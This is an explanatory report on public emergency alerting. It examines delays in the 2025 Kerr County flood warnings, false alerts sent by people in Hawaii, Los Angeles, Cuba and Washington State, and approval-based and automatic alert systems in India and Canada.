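The river at Hunt reached flood stage at about 3am and peaked at 37.5 feet at 5.10am.

The Austin/San Antonio office had decided to give every flash flood warning a damage tag high enough to set off phones, because its area floods so easily. The 1.14am warning reached phones because of this policy, and might otherwise have woken nobody. But the policy also meant that residents could no longer tell from a phone alert that a flood was likely to be unusually bad.

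Another fixed rule helps explain why Kerrville had a lead time of only 26 minutes. Forecasters issued a river flood warning for the city at 3.33am, but the system is set not to send warnings of that type to phones, television or weather radio. Kerrville's first phone alert came at 5.34am. If the earlier warning had set off phones, people would have had about 147 minutes, though some might have ignored it because it predicted only moderate flooding.

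### The CodeRED request

At 4.22am a firefighter radioed from Hunt to ask for a CodeRED alert telling residents to find higher ground. The dispatcher replied, "We have to get that approved with our supervisor." Lee Pool, chief of Hunt's volunteer fire department, says he made the request, according to The Texas Tribune's *As the floods hit, Kerrville officials' messages show lack of information* (2025). Floodwater had blocked the road in front of him and then behind him.

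Sheriff Larry Leitha told state lawmakers that a supervisor approved the alert within a minute, but that it did not go out until 5.01am (KSAT, 2025). He said the dispatchers were overwhelmed (Texas Public Radio, *Kerr County officials confirm 40-min lag in response on July 4*, 2025). Recordings released to The Texas Tribune (2025) and other outlets show that two dispatchers were on duty and that the county received more than 400 calls for help.

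By the sheriff's account, approval took one minute and finding someone free to send the message took 38. Other reports attribute the delay to the wait for a supervisor. If the sheriff is right, removing the approval step would have saved a minute, while letting a dispatcher send a prepared message with one click might have saved more than half an hour.

CodeRED would have missed many people in any case, because people had to sign up for its text alerts and holidaymakers had little reason to. The county also had permission to alert every phone in a chosen area through IPAWS. NBC 5's *FEMA records show Kerr County didn't alert all cellphones as flooding began* found that the county had not done so.

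### What the Texas hearings and reports found

In July 2025, three Kerr County leaders told lawmakers where they had been when the flooding began: the sheriff was asleep; William Thomas, the emergency management coordinator, was ill and asleep, with no appointed deputy; and Rob Kelly, the county's chief executive, was at a lake near Austin. Kelly had said on the day of the flood that the county had "no reason to believe" it would be so severe. The county's emergency plan already set out when to step up monitoring and consider evacuations, according to The Texas Tribune's *Kerr County officials failed to follow certain aspects of disaster plan* (2025).

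State lawmakers later wrote that county officials had been "substantially absent from duty". The Texas Senate and House General Investigating Committees' *Report on the Camp Mystic Flood Disaster of July 4, 2025* (2026) deals mainly with the girls' summer camp, upstream of Hunt, where 28 people died. The camp's director and a night watchman were awake to monitor the weather. The 1.14am warning named Hunt as a place that would flood, but the director did not start evacuating the camp until about 3am, when water was already reaching the cabins. Until then, all the children could have walked the short distance to higher ground.

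Campers and counsellors at Camp Mystic could not have phones in the cabins, and the mobile signal was unreliable. The camp had loudspeakers, which played music at bedtime, but nobody used them to order an evacuation. In September 2026 the Texas Rangers, a state police force, said they believed camp leaders had committed crimes including manslaughter (DeGuzman (2026), in *Texas Rangers pursuing Camp Mystic criminal investigation*).

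### Would an automatic trigger have helped?

A trigger on the river gauge at Hunt would have helped people downstream. The gauge sent readings every 15 minutes, and each took six or seven minutes to arrive, so the first reading at flood stage would have reached the software between about 3.07am and 3.22am. That is at least 41 minutes before the first flash flood emergency and well over an hour and a half before the county's alert.

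The same trigger would have come too late for Camp Mystic, which is about five miles upstream of the gauge. The South Fork of the river had no gauge above Hunt. In the previous decade, Kerr County had tried to get about $1 million for better gauges and flood warnings, but the state turned it down, according to Michigan Public (2025).

Rainfall would have been a better trigger for the camp than the river, and forecasters had in effect already used it when they issued a warning at 1.14am. That warning went through IPAWS as a CAP message with a defined area. A receiver at the camp could have compared that area with its own location and switched on the loudspeakers, without any new sensor. People would then have had well over an hour to walk uphill, even if they had no phone or signal.

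Camp Mystic received too few flash flood warnings for the usual objection, that frequent false alarms would teach people to ignore the loudspeakers, to matter much there. The Texas state climatologist found only two warnings for the camp in June, July or August between October 2007 and the start of July 2025. Even if both were false alarms, they would have meant two disrupted nights in almost 18 years. A siren network covering the whole county would sound more often, because it would respond to warnings for a much larger area.

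Valencia shows how hard it can be to choose the river level that triggers an alert. The water in the Poyo ravine rose around midday, fell, and then rose again far more violently. A low threshold could have alerted people hours before the deadly flood, but some might have gone back to their garages by evening. A high threshold would have delayed the alert until the evidence was clearer. By 6.43pm, when the flow was 1,686 cubic metres per second, the water would have passed any reasonable threshold. An alert then would have come 88 minutes before the real one, but only 17 minutes before the worst hour began. Software connected to the gauge could have sent an alert even sooner, because it would not have had to wait for an e-mail.

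Gauges also fail, often in the most serious floods. The one at Hunt recorded its last level at 5.10am. An older warning system on the Guadalupe had fallen into disrepair years before. Software should therefore never treat missing readings as a sign of safety. If a gauge stops reporting during heavy rain, the software could call a duty officer at once and rely on the next gauge and on radar. Requiring high readings from two gauges would prevent some false alarms, but on a river with few gauges it could delay the warning until the flood had travelled several miles.

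An alert that goes out on time can still fail at night. The National Weather Service set off phones in Kerr County repeatedly from 1.14am, but more than 100 people there died. Some phones were off, out of range or set to block alerts, and some people woke and stayed where they were. Sirens reach people without phones, but they are designed mainly for people outdoors and can also sound late. In Comfort, downstream of Kerrville, the sirens sounded at 10.52am, eight minutes before the river peaked.

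### Sending unless someone objects

Under a default-to-send rule, like the time limit suggested for Mount Rainier's sirens, an alert goes out unless someone stops it in time. Such a rule would suit Kerr County, where nobody argued against an alert. If a prepared message had gone out automatically five minutes after the firefighter's request, people in Hunt would have received it at 4.27am, 34 minutes before the time the sheriff gave and 43 minutes before the river peaked.

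A rule that alerts go out automatically unless an official stops them might have changed nothing in Valencia. The senior officials were present, and by Suárez's account they stopped the message on purpose, so they could have stopped an automatic one too. The rule would have to limit the reasons for stopping an alert. Officials could stop one if they had evidence that no flood was coming, but not because a mayor had not yet heard about it. The rule could also require them to record the reason and the time, which would make later inquiries much easier.

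A timer can also release a bad draft. A ten-minute timer started at 6.38pm would have sent Valencia's alert to the towns below the dam but not to those along the ravine. Authorities that want to use a timer need to prepare the alert areas and instructions for each river in advance, including when to go upstairs and when to leave.

### Reforms since the floods

Valencia's officials have become much quicker to send alerts. During Storm Adam in October 2026, the Generalitat sent six ES-Alert messages and held four Cecopi meetings, starting two days before the floods, according to El Plural's *La gestión de la DANA Adam subraya aun más las mentiras* (2026). TodoAlicante reports that the Generalitat has also added algorithms that analyse calls to 112. These could help staff notice a flood that no gauge has measured, but people still decide whether to send the alert.

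Texas has moved closer to automatic triggers. In December 2025 a Kerr County project team proposed a system that would use more than 100 rain and river gauges and sound sirens when the river reached a set level, according to The Texas Tribune. The legislature set aside $50 million for sirens, gauges and related equipment in 30 counties, and by June 2026 more than two dozen were planning where to put sirens, according to Click2Houston's *Dozens of Texas counties working on plans to install flood warning sirens* (2026). State rules require every siren to have backup power and both on-site and remote manual controls (Texas Water Development Board's *SB3 Project Plan Packet template*).

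The county has not yet built that system. Satija and Grunau (2026), in *Kerr County has new flood sirens*, found six sirens and nine river gauges in place by July 2026, including one on the South Fork. The *Flood Warning System Frequently Asked Questions* from UGRA, the river authority, lists three possible triggers for the sirens: federal emergency warnings, measured rain or river levels, and a manual decision by the county. In the 2025 flood, sirens triggered only by a federal flash flood emergency would have sounded at 4.03am, about an hour after Camp Mystic began to evacuate.

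For now, Shorey Harmon, the county's new emergency coordinator, decides whether to sound the sirens. Harmon said in June that he was fully able to activate them and would rely on federal warnings and gauge readings, but that the exact procedure was still a "work in progress". Kerr County says the final version will define who can trigger a siren and under what conditions. Stuart Gross, an official in the nearby city of Ingram, told Satija and Grunau that he wanted an automatic system and that one needing a person to push the button would be no good. He has a point about staffing, since Harmon is the only employee listed on the emergency office's website. An automatic trigger with a manual override would still let Harmon sound the sirens early, and it would work while he was asleep.

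## False alerts sent by people: Hawaii, Los Angeles, Cuba and Washington State

A person who can approve a warning can also send one by mistake. In January 2018, an officer in Hawaii sent a false missile alert to the whole state. In January 2025, an evacuation alert meant for one part of Los Angeles County went to all of it. In August 2026, phones across much of Cuba received a false earthquake alert, apparently because of a test. That November, staff in Washington State sounded 121 tsunami sirens when no tsunami was coming. No sensor or detection software failed in any of these cases.

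Nobody knows how common such mistakes are. DHS OIG's *FEMA's Oversight of the Integrated Public Alert & Warning System (IPAWS)* (2018) counts more than 36,000 alerts sent through the US gateway between April 2012 and January 2018. Based on what FEMA told them, the inspectors judged errors to be infrequent, but FEMA did not officially track errors and authorities did not have to report them. The error rates of people and automatic systems therefore cannot be compared fairly.

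### Hawaii: a drill mistaken for an attack

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency had spent months practising for a ballistic missile attack. Each drill began with a mock call from US Pacific Command, the military headquarters for the region, and ended when a warning officer sent a test message to IPAWS, which was not supposed to pass it on to the public. *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii* (Wiley, 2018) gives the FCC investigators' timeline.

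On 13 January 2018 the night shift completed a drill without trouble. The night supervisor then decided to run another, unannounced, at the 8am shift change, because a real attack would be hard to respond to then. The night supervisor mentioned this to the incoming supervisor, who thought the drill was for the departing staff, so nobody was supervising the day shift when the drill call came at 8.05am.

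The night supervisor played a recording that began and ended with the words "exercise, exercise, exercise". The middle came from the script for a real alert and included the sentence "This is not a drill". Three officers heard it on a speakerphone. The officer at the alerting terminal later wrote of hearing "this is not a drill" but not "exercise", and of believing the attack was real. The other two understood that it was a drill.

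At 8.07am the officer opened a menu that listed live and test templates together and chose the live missile alert. The confirmation prompt, "Are you sure that you want to send this Alert?", was the same one used for tests and did not repeat the message text. The officer clicked "yes", and people across Hawaii received a phone alert telling them to take shelter immediately.

The officer refused to speak to the investigators, so at first they could not tell whether the officer had sent a live alert on purpose or picked the wrong template. The FCC's final report accepted that the officer believed the threat was real, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*. A clearer menu helps someone who is trying to send a test, so it would not have stopped this officer, who meant to send a live alert.

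The agency did not require anyone else to approve the alert. McGinnis (2018), an FCC official, told the Senate in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that a second officer's sign-off would have prevented it, because only one officer had misunderstood. The four national phone companies transmitted the message within seconds, and the system does not let phone companies or broadcasters question an alert.

### Why the correction took 38 minutes

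The agency discovered its mistake almost immediately. At 8.08am the officer's own phone sounded, and at 8.09am the agency's director told the governor that the alert was false. Phones did not receive a correction until 8.45am. Wiley's timeline shows where the time went:

| Period | Minutes | What the agency did |
|---|---|---|
| 8.07–8.12am | 5 | Discovered the error, told the governor, Pacific Command and Honolulu police, and cancelled the alert |
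| 8.12–8.27am | 15 | Contacted county agencies and broadcasters, and posted a denial on social media |
| 8.27–8.31am | 4 | Chose a message type for the correction and consulted FEMA |
| 8.31–8.45am | 14 | Wrote the correction and sent it |

The cancellation at 8.12am instructed phone networks and broadcasters to stop retransmitting the alert, so a phone that had been switched off or out of range at 8.07am would not receive it later. But the cancellation did not remove the warning from phones and televisions that had already displayed it, and it did not produce an all-clear. Staff had to write and send a second alert to inform people who were already sheltering, whereas in Japan in 2026 phones automatically notified users of the cancellation.

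They had no procedure for doing so. The US broadcast alert system uses fixed event codes, and staff had to meet to decide which one suited a false alarm. They chose "Civil Emergency Message" and called FEMA for advice. Nobody answered the first call, but on the second everyone agreed within 45 seconds. DHS OIG found that the agency did not need FEMA's permission. Staff said they knew this but thought it prudent to ask because the first alert had been so serious. Courtney Harrington, who chaired the state's committee on broadcast alerts, was impatient with the search for the right code, saying "Pick one" in TV Technology's *Missile Launch False Alarm Reveals Warning System Flaws*.

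Most of the 38-minute delay came from the 15 minutes before staff met to plan a correction and the 14 minutes they then needed to prepare and send one. The consultation with FEMA took very little time. The phone version of the correction was 15 words long.

Social media was only somewhat faster. Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii, posted "FALSE ALARM" on Twitter at 8.19am, a minute before the agency posted its own denial, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Emergency Alerting*. The governor shared the agency's denial at 8.24am and later explained that he had not known his Twitter password. Representative Colleen Hanabusa said at the hearing recorded in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hawaii False Missile Alert* (2025) that sirens had meanwhile sounded at Pearl Harbor and workers had fled the base. Someone who had heard both a phone alert and a siren would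 have had good reason to doubt a tweet. McGinnis told the same hearing that authorities should correct a false alert over the systems that carried it, as well as by other means.

### Los Angeles: the target area that never reached the gateway

On 9 January 2025, after two days of wildfires, Los Angeles County prepared an evacuation warning for people near the Kenneth Fire in the San Fernando Valley, but at 3.56pm it went to phones across the entire county, which has about ten million residents.

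County staff had set the target area correctly, according to a congressional report described by Insurance Journal (2025), but the area was missing from what the software saved to IPAWS. Genasys, which supplied the software, thought a network disruption might have caused this. Los Angeles County (2025) told Congress that Genasys had traced the error to version 2 of its user interface, and that the error could not be reproduced. The two explanations are compatible, since an interface that handles a brief loss of connection badly would fail only occasionally. The Long Beach Post reports that the fault no longer exists, but a repair is hard to verify when the fault can't be reproduced.

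In this case, unlike in Hawaii, the staff chose the correct area, but the public received a different message from the one they had approved. A second approver would not have caught the error, because the county's screen showed the correct area. The alert probably went to the whole county instead of failing because CAP accepts a message that has a county code but no polygon.

The Office of Congressman Robert Garcia (2025), which led the congressional review, lists vague wording among the causes of the confusion. The message did not say which area it was for, so people on the other side of the county could not tell that it did not apply to them.

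The county sent a correction after 20 minutes, but messages kept arriving into the next day, according to ABC7's *Investigation underway after millions receive erroneous evacuation alerts during LA wildfires*. The county calls these "echo" alerts. Both the Genasys software and independent tracking systems showed no active messages in IPAWS, yet phones kept sounding. 6abc's *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion* quotes an emailed request for help, sent because all efforts to stop the repeats had failed.

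If IPAWS had no active alert, the repeats most likely came from the phone networks. Sending another cancellation through the gateway would not help if the equipment repeating the alert had not received or acted on the first one. The universal alert numbers that the FCC proposed in 2026 could help block such duplicates.

### Cuba: a disputed network test

Shortly after 3pm on 18 August 2026, Android phones and tablets in nine Cuban provinces sounded an earthquake alarm. *Cubans Challenge ETECSA Over False Earthquake Alarm That Sparked Panic* (Cruz, 2026) puts the number of devices in the millions. Many people ran out of their homes and workplaces. Civil Defence announced on social media that there had been no significant earthquake, according to *Cubans Demand Answers After False Earthquake Alert Sparks Panic Across Provinces* (Smith, 2026).

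Three days later the state telephone company, ETECSA, accepted responsibility and blamed a "technical-human error" by its specialists during routine network tests (Colon, 2026, *ETCSA Acknowledges Responsibility for False Earthquake Alert Sent to Cuban Mobile Phones*).

Enrique Arango Arias, who heads Cuba's National Seismological Service, did not believe the alert was an error, and suggested in a personal Facebook post that someone had sent it deliberately. Delgado (2026), in *Earthquake Alert Deemed Deliberate by Cuban Seismology Chief*, notes that ETECSA did not say who had authorised the test or how it would prevent another error.

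An accident seems more likely, because tests have produced false public warnings in several other places. But ETECSA's explanation has too little detail to rule out a deliberate act, and a seismologist can confirm that there was no earthquake much more easily than find out what happened inside a phone network. Logs like those that US phone companies must keep would help establish the cause, if they showed when the message entered the network and which account sent it.

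If ETECSA's account is right, the alert started at the last step of the warning chain, where technicians with no seismic data could set off an earthquake alarm across most of the country, and no approval rule at Civil Defence or the seismological service would have stopped them. Arango Arias also feared the effect on future warnings, saying, "When the alarm is real, no one will believe it" (Marquez, 2026, *Enrique Arango Warns After False Earthquake Alert*).

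### Washington State: sirens for someone else's warning

At 7.08pm on 29 November 2026, an earthquake of magnitude 7.4 struck near Alaska's Aleutian Islands. Six minutes later the National Tsunami Warning Center issued its first bulletin, with a warning area that did not include Washington. The centre was still evaluating the danger to other coasts. Staff at the state's Alert and Warning Center sounded all 121 of its coastal tsunami sirens anyway, according to The Sequim Post's *False Tsunami Alarm Exposes Gap in Washington's Emergency Warning Procedures* (2026).

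Washington's Emergency Management Division explained on social media that it had decided to sound the tsunami sirens before it understood the complete picture. Its spokesperson, Karina Shagren, said in OPB's *Washington Emergency Management takes blame for false tsunami siren* (2026) that well-meaning staff had seen the warning and activated the sirens "before fully understanding the warning". After the wail, the sirens play a recorded message saying that the National Weather Service has issued a tsunami warning, but it had issued none for Washington.

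People evacuated when the sirens sounded. Traffic backed up in Ocean Shores, as KIRO 7's *False tsunami alarm causes panic for WA coastal communities* (2026) reports, and the emergency dispatch centre in Grays Harbor County took more than 900 calls in 90 minutes. Matt Lessnau, a city councillor in Ilwaco, heard reports of gridlock and minor collisions. He told OPB that the mistake "did put lives at risk".

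Emergency staff in Clallam County learned of the activation when they heard the sirens. State procedure is to sound the sirens before notifying local agencies, to save time. The county then had to find out whether the threat was real before it could tell people to go home. The sheriff's office posted an all-clear on the social network Nextdoor at 8.23pm, 69 minutes after the bulletin.

The one clue that the sirens were wrong was that phones and weather radios stayed silent that evening, when a real warning would have set them off too. But few people know this, and someone near a beach would be unwise to rely on it.

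Staff had plenty of time to finish reading the bulletin. A tsunami from Alaska takes at least three and a half hours to reach Washington, while one from the Cascadia fault zone off the state's coast could arrive in 10 to 20 minutes, according to Nutting (2026), in *When the Sirens Are Not a Test*. A five-minute check would use about 2 per cent of the available time for the Alaskan tsunami and between a quarter and a half for the Cascadia one. Washington's emphasis on speed makes sense for a Cascadia earthquake. For a distant one, the procedure could require staff to confirm the warning area before sending an alert. The bulletin gives the earthquake's location, so staff would know which kind it was.

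### Which safeguards would have worked

The table gives the probable effect of five safeguards on each incident, and the delay each would add to a real warning.

| Safeguard | Hawaii | Los Angeles | Cuba | Washington | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second approver | Prevents it | No effect | Might prevent it | Already expected of staff | One to three minutes |
| Separate test and live systems | Little effect | No effect | Probably prevents it | No effect | Seconds |
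| Area check | No effect | Prevents it | Unclear | Prevents it | Seconds |
| Prewritten correction | Much faster correction | Somewhat faster correction | Faster correction | Much faster correction | None |
| Better practice | Might prevent it | No effect | Unclear | Might prevent it | None |

### A second approver

Hawaii introduced a two-person rule within weeks. Two officers now have to sign in and validate every alert and every test.

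Shagren told The Sequim Post that Washington already expected at least two staff on duty to review a tsunami bulletin together before deciding. Whether they did so on 29 November is still under review. If they did, the case shows that two people can make the same mistake when they read the same document in a hurry.

Having the officers read the bulletin together may be part of the problem. Suppose each officer misreads one bulletin in 100. If they read separately and must agree, both will get it wrong about once in 10,000 bulletins. If the second officer hears the first one's conclusion and accepts it without checking half the time, a wrong reading gets through about once in 200. The second officer should therefore name the warning area and alert level before hearing the first officer's conclusion. In Hawaii, a second approver would have helped because the other officers had already reached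 the correct conclusion on their own.

A second approval apparently took less than three minutes in the Kerr County and Valencia floods. It takes much longer when only one person is on duty, or when the second person is asleep or answering emergency calls.

McGinnis recommended a second validator only for high-impact alerts that affect a large share of the population. A mistaken flood alert for one valley sends some people uphill unnecessarily, but delaying a correct one until a second person approves it could lead to deaths. A false alert to an entire state does far more harm, and the state agency sending it is more likely to have two people on duty.

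### Keeping tests away from the public

Hawaii's officers used the same interface and login for tests and live alerts. Wiley found that other agencies usually had to log in to the live system separately, and that some alerting software marked test screens with colours or watermarks. The FCC's final report recommended similar measures, according to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert*.

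None of this would have stopped an officer who believed that missiles were on their way, unless the drill had used a terminal that could send only tests. The Cuban alert would probably not have gone out if ETECSA's technicians had been working on equipment with no connection to the public's phones.

Labelling a message as a test, as CAP's "Test" status does, is a much weaker way to separate tests from real warnings, because the label can be lost in transmission. In May 2018 a tsunami warning centre sent a test message with the correct test code. Something along the route retransmitted it in a shortened form without the code, and it set off the emergency system for television and radio in Alaska, according to Insurance Journal (2018).

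The same week, an official in Jefferson County, Washington, tried to test his county's tsunami sirens with a new phone app. Those sirens stayed silent, but the ones in neighbouring Clallam County told people to evacuate to higher ground. The state blamed a combination of human error and a lack of restriction in the app, according to the Peninsula Daily News. An app that let each official control only their own county's sirens would have prevented this. Clallam County has had two false tsunami alarms in under nine years, neither from a tsunami centre.

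Logging in to a separate live system takes a few seconds. A more serious risk is that an officer in a real emergency forgets to switch and sends the warning to a test system, where nobody receives it. The software could reduce this risk by showing which phone networks and broadcasters had accepted the message, so a blank list would reveal the mistake.

Separation can't be complete either, because engineers sometimes need to check the route that real alerts take. Six months after the Hawaii alert, the FCC (2018) adopted rules that made it easier to run "live code tests", which use real event codes on the broadcast system.

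### Checking the area

In Los Angeles, the check would have had to come after the message reached the IPAWS gateway. IPAWS could send back the area it had received and an estimate of its population, and the county's software could compare this area with the one staff had approved. If the two differed greatly, the software would hold the alert and show both maps. If they matched, the check would take a second or two and require no action from staff.

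An ordinary preview would not have been enough, because it would have shown the county's own copy of the alert, which was correct. DHS OIG found in 2018 that FEMA did not even require alerting software to let users preview or cancel an alert. FEMA had recommended these functions to vendors in 2015, and after the inspection it agreed to write them into its agreements with alerting authorities.

A similar check would have stopped the Washington sirens. The tsunami centre's bulletins identify the areas under warning, so the siren software could compare those areas with the sirens an officer has selected. If no warning covered Washington, the software would ask the officer for a reason before continuing. It makes sense for software to check the officer's selection, because comparing two lists of places is easy for a program, but a hurried person can get it wrong. Officers would still need a quick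 override for a strong local earthquake, because people could die during the wait for a bulletin.

The congressional report on Los Angeles recommended that messages name the places to evacuate and include the time. Recipients are the last people who can check whether an alert applies to their area, and a place name lets people elsewhere disregard one that has spread too far. The time would have shown that an echo of the alert the next morning was old.

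### Corrections written in advance

A good correction can end a false alert quickly, though it cannot prevent one. If Hawaii had had a correction template and a rule that staff send it with the cancellation, people could have known by 8.12am that there was no missile, 33 minutes earlier than they did. The agency has since written a template. Because a correction template does not delay real warnings, it is the easiest of these safeguards to justify.

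Almost nine years later, Washington had procedures for activating its sirens but still had none for telling residents that it had activated them by mistake, Shagren confirmed. The state has since made temporary changes while the review continues. The sirens can already play spoken messages, so the state could record an all-clear in English and Spanish and broadcast it through them.

The main danger is that someone retracts a true alert. Each template therefore needs a rule about whose confirmation is enough to release it. For a missile that would be Pacific Command, and for a tsunami the warning centre. A single phone call would have been enough to confirm that each alert was false. Pacific Command already knew that no missile had been launched when Hawaii's director contacted it at 8.10am, and the tsunami centre had never issued a warning for Washington.

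### Practice

Drills and tests can cause false alerts. The Hawaii alert came from a drill, the two errors of May 2018 came from tests, and so did the Cuban alert if ETECSA is right. Wiley found that Hawaii ran an unusually large number of drills without notice, while other agencies normally scheduled theirs in advance.

Yet most authorities need more practice, because they hardly ever send a real alert. An official may have to use the software for the first time in years during an emergency such as a fire. Of the 36,000 US alerts in the inspectors' count, 96 per cent were about the weather and 2 per cent about child abductions. That leaves about 720 for everything else, including evacuations and chemical spills, over almost six years. By the end of that period 1,030 authorities could send alerts, so the average was fewer than one each.

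FEMA runs a closed IPAWS test laboratory where staff can practise without reaching the public, and McGinnis recommended using it regularly. Hawaii's missile drill always ended with someone sending a message, which teaches staff that this is the correct response to the call. The checklist did not include correcting a false alert, so nobody had rehearsed it. Some drills should end with a correction, and others with a decision not to warn. For Washington, a useful exercise would be a bulletin about a large Alaskan earthquake where the right response is to leave the sirens off and wait for the next bulletin.

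## One standard, two choices: approval in India and automatic earthquake alerts in Canada

India and Canada both send public warnings as CAP messages. In India, a state official approves most alerts before the public receives them, while in Canada, software sends earthquake alerts to phones, radios and televisions without anyone's approval. Neither country applies one rule to every hazard. Canadian forecasters still issue tornado warnings, and India lets its forecasting agencies skip the state's approval when time is very short.

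### India: who proposes, approves and delivers an alert

India's national alert platform, SACHET, replaced a system in which agencies passed warnings on by e-mail and phone. C-DOT, a government telecoms laboratory, built and maintains SACHET, and the National Disaster Management Authority (NDMA) oversees it. After a pilot in Tamil Nadu, the platform opened nationwide in August 2021.

*India's SACHET Public Warning System* (Dixit, Bakthan and Acland, 2025) describes how India divides the work of issuing alerts. Five national agencies detect hazards and write the alerts. For example, the India Meteorological Department covers storms and earthquakes, and the Central Water Commission covers floods. Thirty-six disaster management authorities, one for each state and union territory, decide whether to release the alerts. Four phone companies, which together have over 99 per cent of the mobile market,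 deliver them.

If the Meteorological Department expects a flood in Tamil Nadu, for example, it produces a CAP message with the hazard, area, severity and timing. SACHET uses the area to route the message to Tamil Nadu's disaster authority, and notifies the responsible officials by phone and e-mail.

An official logs in with a password and a one-time code. The screen shows the alert's colour, from green (no action) to red (take action), and a map of the affected area. The official can remove districts that are not at risk, check an automatic translation into Tamil, and choose channels such as texts, television or sirens. The alert can go out immediately or at a scheduled time, and sending it requires a second one-time code.

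The second code makes an accidental alert less likely, but it confirms only who is sending the message. An official who mistakenly believes there is a danger, as Hawaii's officer did in 2018, can still enter the code.

With CAP, the official edits one file, and every channel then uses the corrected area and text. Some equipment, such as railway station displays, could not read CAP, so C-DOT wrote software to convert the messages instead of replacing the hardware.

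### How slow delivery hid the cost of approval

For its first few years, SACHET sent warnings to phones by text message. The phone companies had to list every phone connected to the masts in the danger area, which took up to 90 minutes, and then queue a separate text for each one. They have since sped this up, partly by preparing lists for high-priority regions in advance.

By May 2025, SACHET had issued more than 30,640 alerts. About a third were sent as texts, which totaled 44 billion, or roughly 4.2 million for each alert sent this way. Thunderstorms, lightning and heavy rain accounted for about four-fifths of the texts. India's planning allows less than 30 minutes to warn of lightning, so some of those texts probably arrived after the storm.

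It is unclear how long officials take to approve an alert. SACHET records how long each alert takes to go out, but only NDMA can see the combined figures for all the states, and Dixit and colleagues do not give an average.

A slow approval would have been hard to notice while delivery was also slow, but faster delivery makes the approval step much more important. If an official took ten minutes to approve an alert and the phone companies took 90 minutes to deliver it, approval would account for a tenth of the delay. If cell broadcast delivered the same alert in ten seconds, approval would account for 98 per cent.

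### Alerts that skip approval and alerts that never go out

At a workshop in August 2022, the forecasting agencies asked for permission to send alerts directly when a hazard was less than 30 minutes away. Dixit and colleagues report that SACHET's procedures allow this for hazards with extremely short lead times, but they do not say how often agencies have done it. An alert sent without the state's approval is not necessarily automatic, because a forecaster may still have decided to issue it.

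The agencies also complained that states had not released some of their alerts, without explaining why. Some of those decisions may have been sensible. The Meteorological Department's short-term warnings covered entire districts even when only a small part was at risk, and state officials said this caused false alarms. But without an explanation, an agency cannot tell whether a state rejected an alert deliberately or never opened it.

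CAP already provides a way to fix this. A message of type "Error" can reject an earlier one, and its `note` field can give the reason. India could require states to send one whenever they decline an alert. NDMA, which already questions states about delays, could then focus on alerts that received no reply.

Approval has not prevented excessive alerts either. One state authority sent 124 million texts about a cyclone that stayed 300 km offshore and posed no immediate threat to the state. C-DOT and NDMA responded with workshops on choosing smaller areas and sending alerts in proportion to the danger.

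### The suspension of cell broadcast in June 2026

India launched cell broadcast on 2 May 2026 with a test that sounded a siren on phones around noon, according to News On AIR's *Government launches indigenous Cell Broadcast System for instant disaster alerts* (2026). NDMA suspended the system on 12 June.

State disaster units in Haryana and Uttar Pradesh had sent alerts around midnight, according to Business Today's *NDMA temporarily halts emergency broadcast network for disaster alerts over glitch* (2026), which cites a report in The Hindu that one reached the prime minister's phone. NDMA called the suspension a precaution and did not explain what had gone wrong. Republic World's *Emergency Weather Alerts Trigger Midnight Confusion* reports that people across northern India had recently received repeated warnings of thunderstorms, lightning, wind and rain, with tones that overrode silent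 mode on many phones.

If these reports are right, the technology worked as officials intended. The states had decided to send the alerts, so a further approval step might not have stopped them. India seems to have lacked a firm national rule on which warnings justify waking people. Officials had spent years approving weather texts, which a sleeping person can easily miss, and the same habits had very different effects once each approval could set off a siren. Specialists quoted in *India’s Emergency Weather Alert 'Cell Broadcast' Tech System Faces An Overuse Trust* (Kanchwala, 2026) want alerts sorted more clearly by urgency and warn that people may stop responding to frequent sirens.

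SACHET already has the features for such a rule. For example, only red alerts could use cell broadcast at night, while officials could send orange ones by text or schedule them for the morning. Unlike a second approver, this rule would not slow down urgent warnings.

Suspending the whole service also removed the fastest way to send flash flood or tsunami warnings to phones. NDMA could instead have stopped the states from using cell broadcast for routine storms and left it available for the most dangerous hazards.

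The service appears to have resumed by September. That month, Hindustan Times' *C-DOT developing interactive disaster alerts for mobile users* (2026) described NDMA's current system as reaching phones in less than ten seconds, and SACHET's texts are normally much slower. C-DOT is also developing a way for people to ask questions about an alert by voice. If software answers these questions, an official can approve the information it uses but not each answer.

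India still needs text messages alongside cell broadcast. About 204 million people there use basic phones, many of which cannot receive cell broadcasts or have the function switched off. Texts also produce delivery reports, so officials can see how many people an alert reached. Failures are harder to study with cell broadcast because it produces no such reports.

### Canada's gateway and its list of urgent alerts

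In Canada, federal, provincial and territorial agencies send their CAP messages to a single national gateway, which Pelmorex, the company behind The Weather Network, originally built. The gateway checks that the sender is authorised and that the message follows the Canadian CAP profile, then passes it to broadcasters and phone companies. The public knows the system as Alert Ready.

The profile requires an event code from a national list and a standard location code, both of which CAP leaves optional. Together with polygons, these codes let channels target the same alert in different ways. During an earthquake alert in February 2025, phone companies used a polygon to select masts, while radio and television stations used the boundaries of census subdivisions.

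Canada also uses one of CAP's optional `parameter` fields to mark alerts for immediate broadcast. If the value is "Yes", broadcasters must interrupt their programmes and phone companies must send the alert. Authorities can use this marker only for types of emergency on an agreed national list, which includes tornadoes, flash floods, tsunamis and earthquakes.

In Canada, officials decided in advance which kinds of emergency could interrupt people. In India, the state official chose the channel for each alert. Canada's approach is more consistent, and it works when no official is available, as an earthquake alert must. Its weakness is that broadcasters have to transmit a marked alert even if it looks wrong.

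A national list does not always prevent excessive alerts. On 9 June 2026, three days before India suspended cell broadcast, some people in southern Manitoba received an unusually high number of tornado and thunderstorm alerts. Alert Ready (2026) announced an investigation with the weather service and phone companies but no suspension, so people could still receive a tornado warning while engineers looked for the cause.

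### Earthquake alerts without approval

Canada's earthquake early warning system began operating in British Columbia in May 2024 and has more than 400 sensors, according to Oregon Hazards Lab's *Earthquake Early Warning is Now Available in Canada* (2024). Natural Resources Canada, the federal department that runs it, extended it to parts of Quebec and Ontario in November 2025.

Natural Resources Canada's *Earthquake Early Warning* (2026) describes a system that issues alerts without human approval. If the software estimates a magnitude of at least 5 and predicts an intensity of at least 4, it sends the area to be warned to the national alerting system, which distributes the alert to phones, radios and televisions.

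Operators of railways, bridges and other infrastructure can get alerts at magnitude 4 and intensity 3. These lower thresholds make sense because a needless alert that opens a fire station's doors disturbs far fewer people than one that wakes a city. These operators receive separate, authenticated messages with more technical detail, and many are still preparing equipment that can respond automatically.

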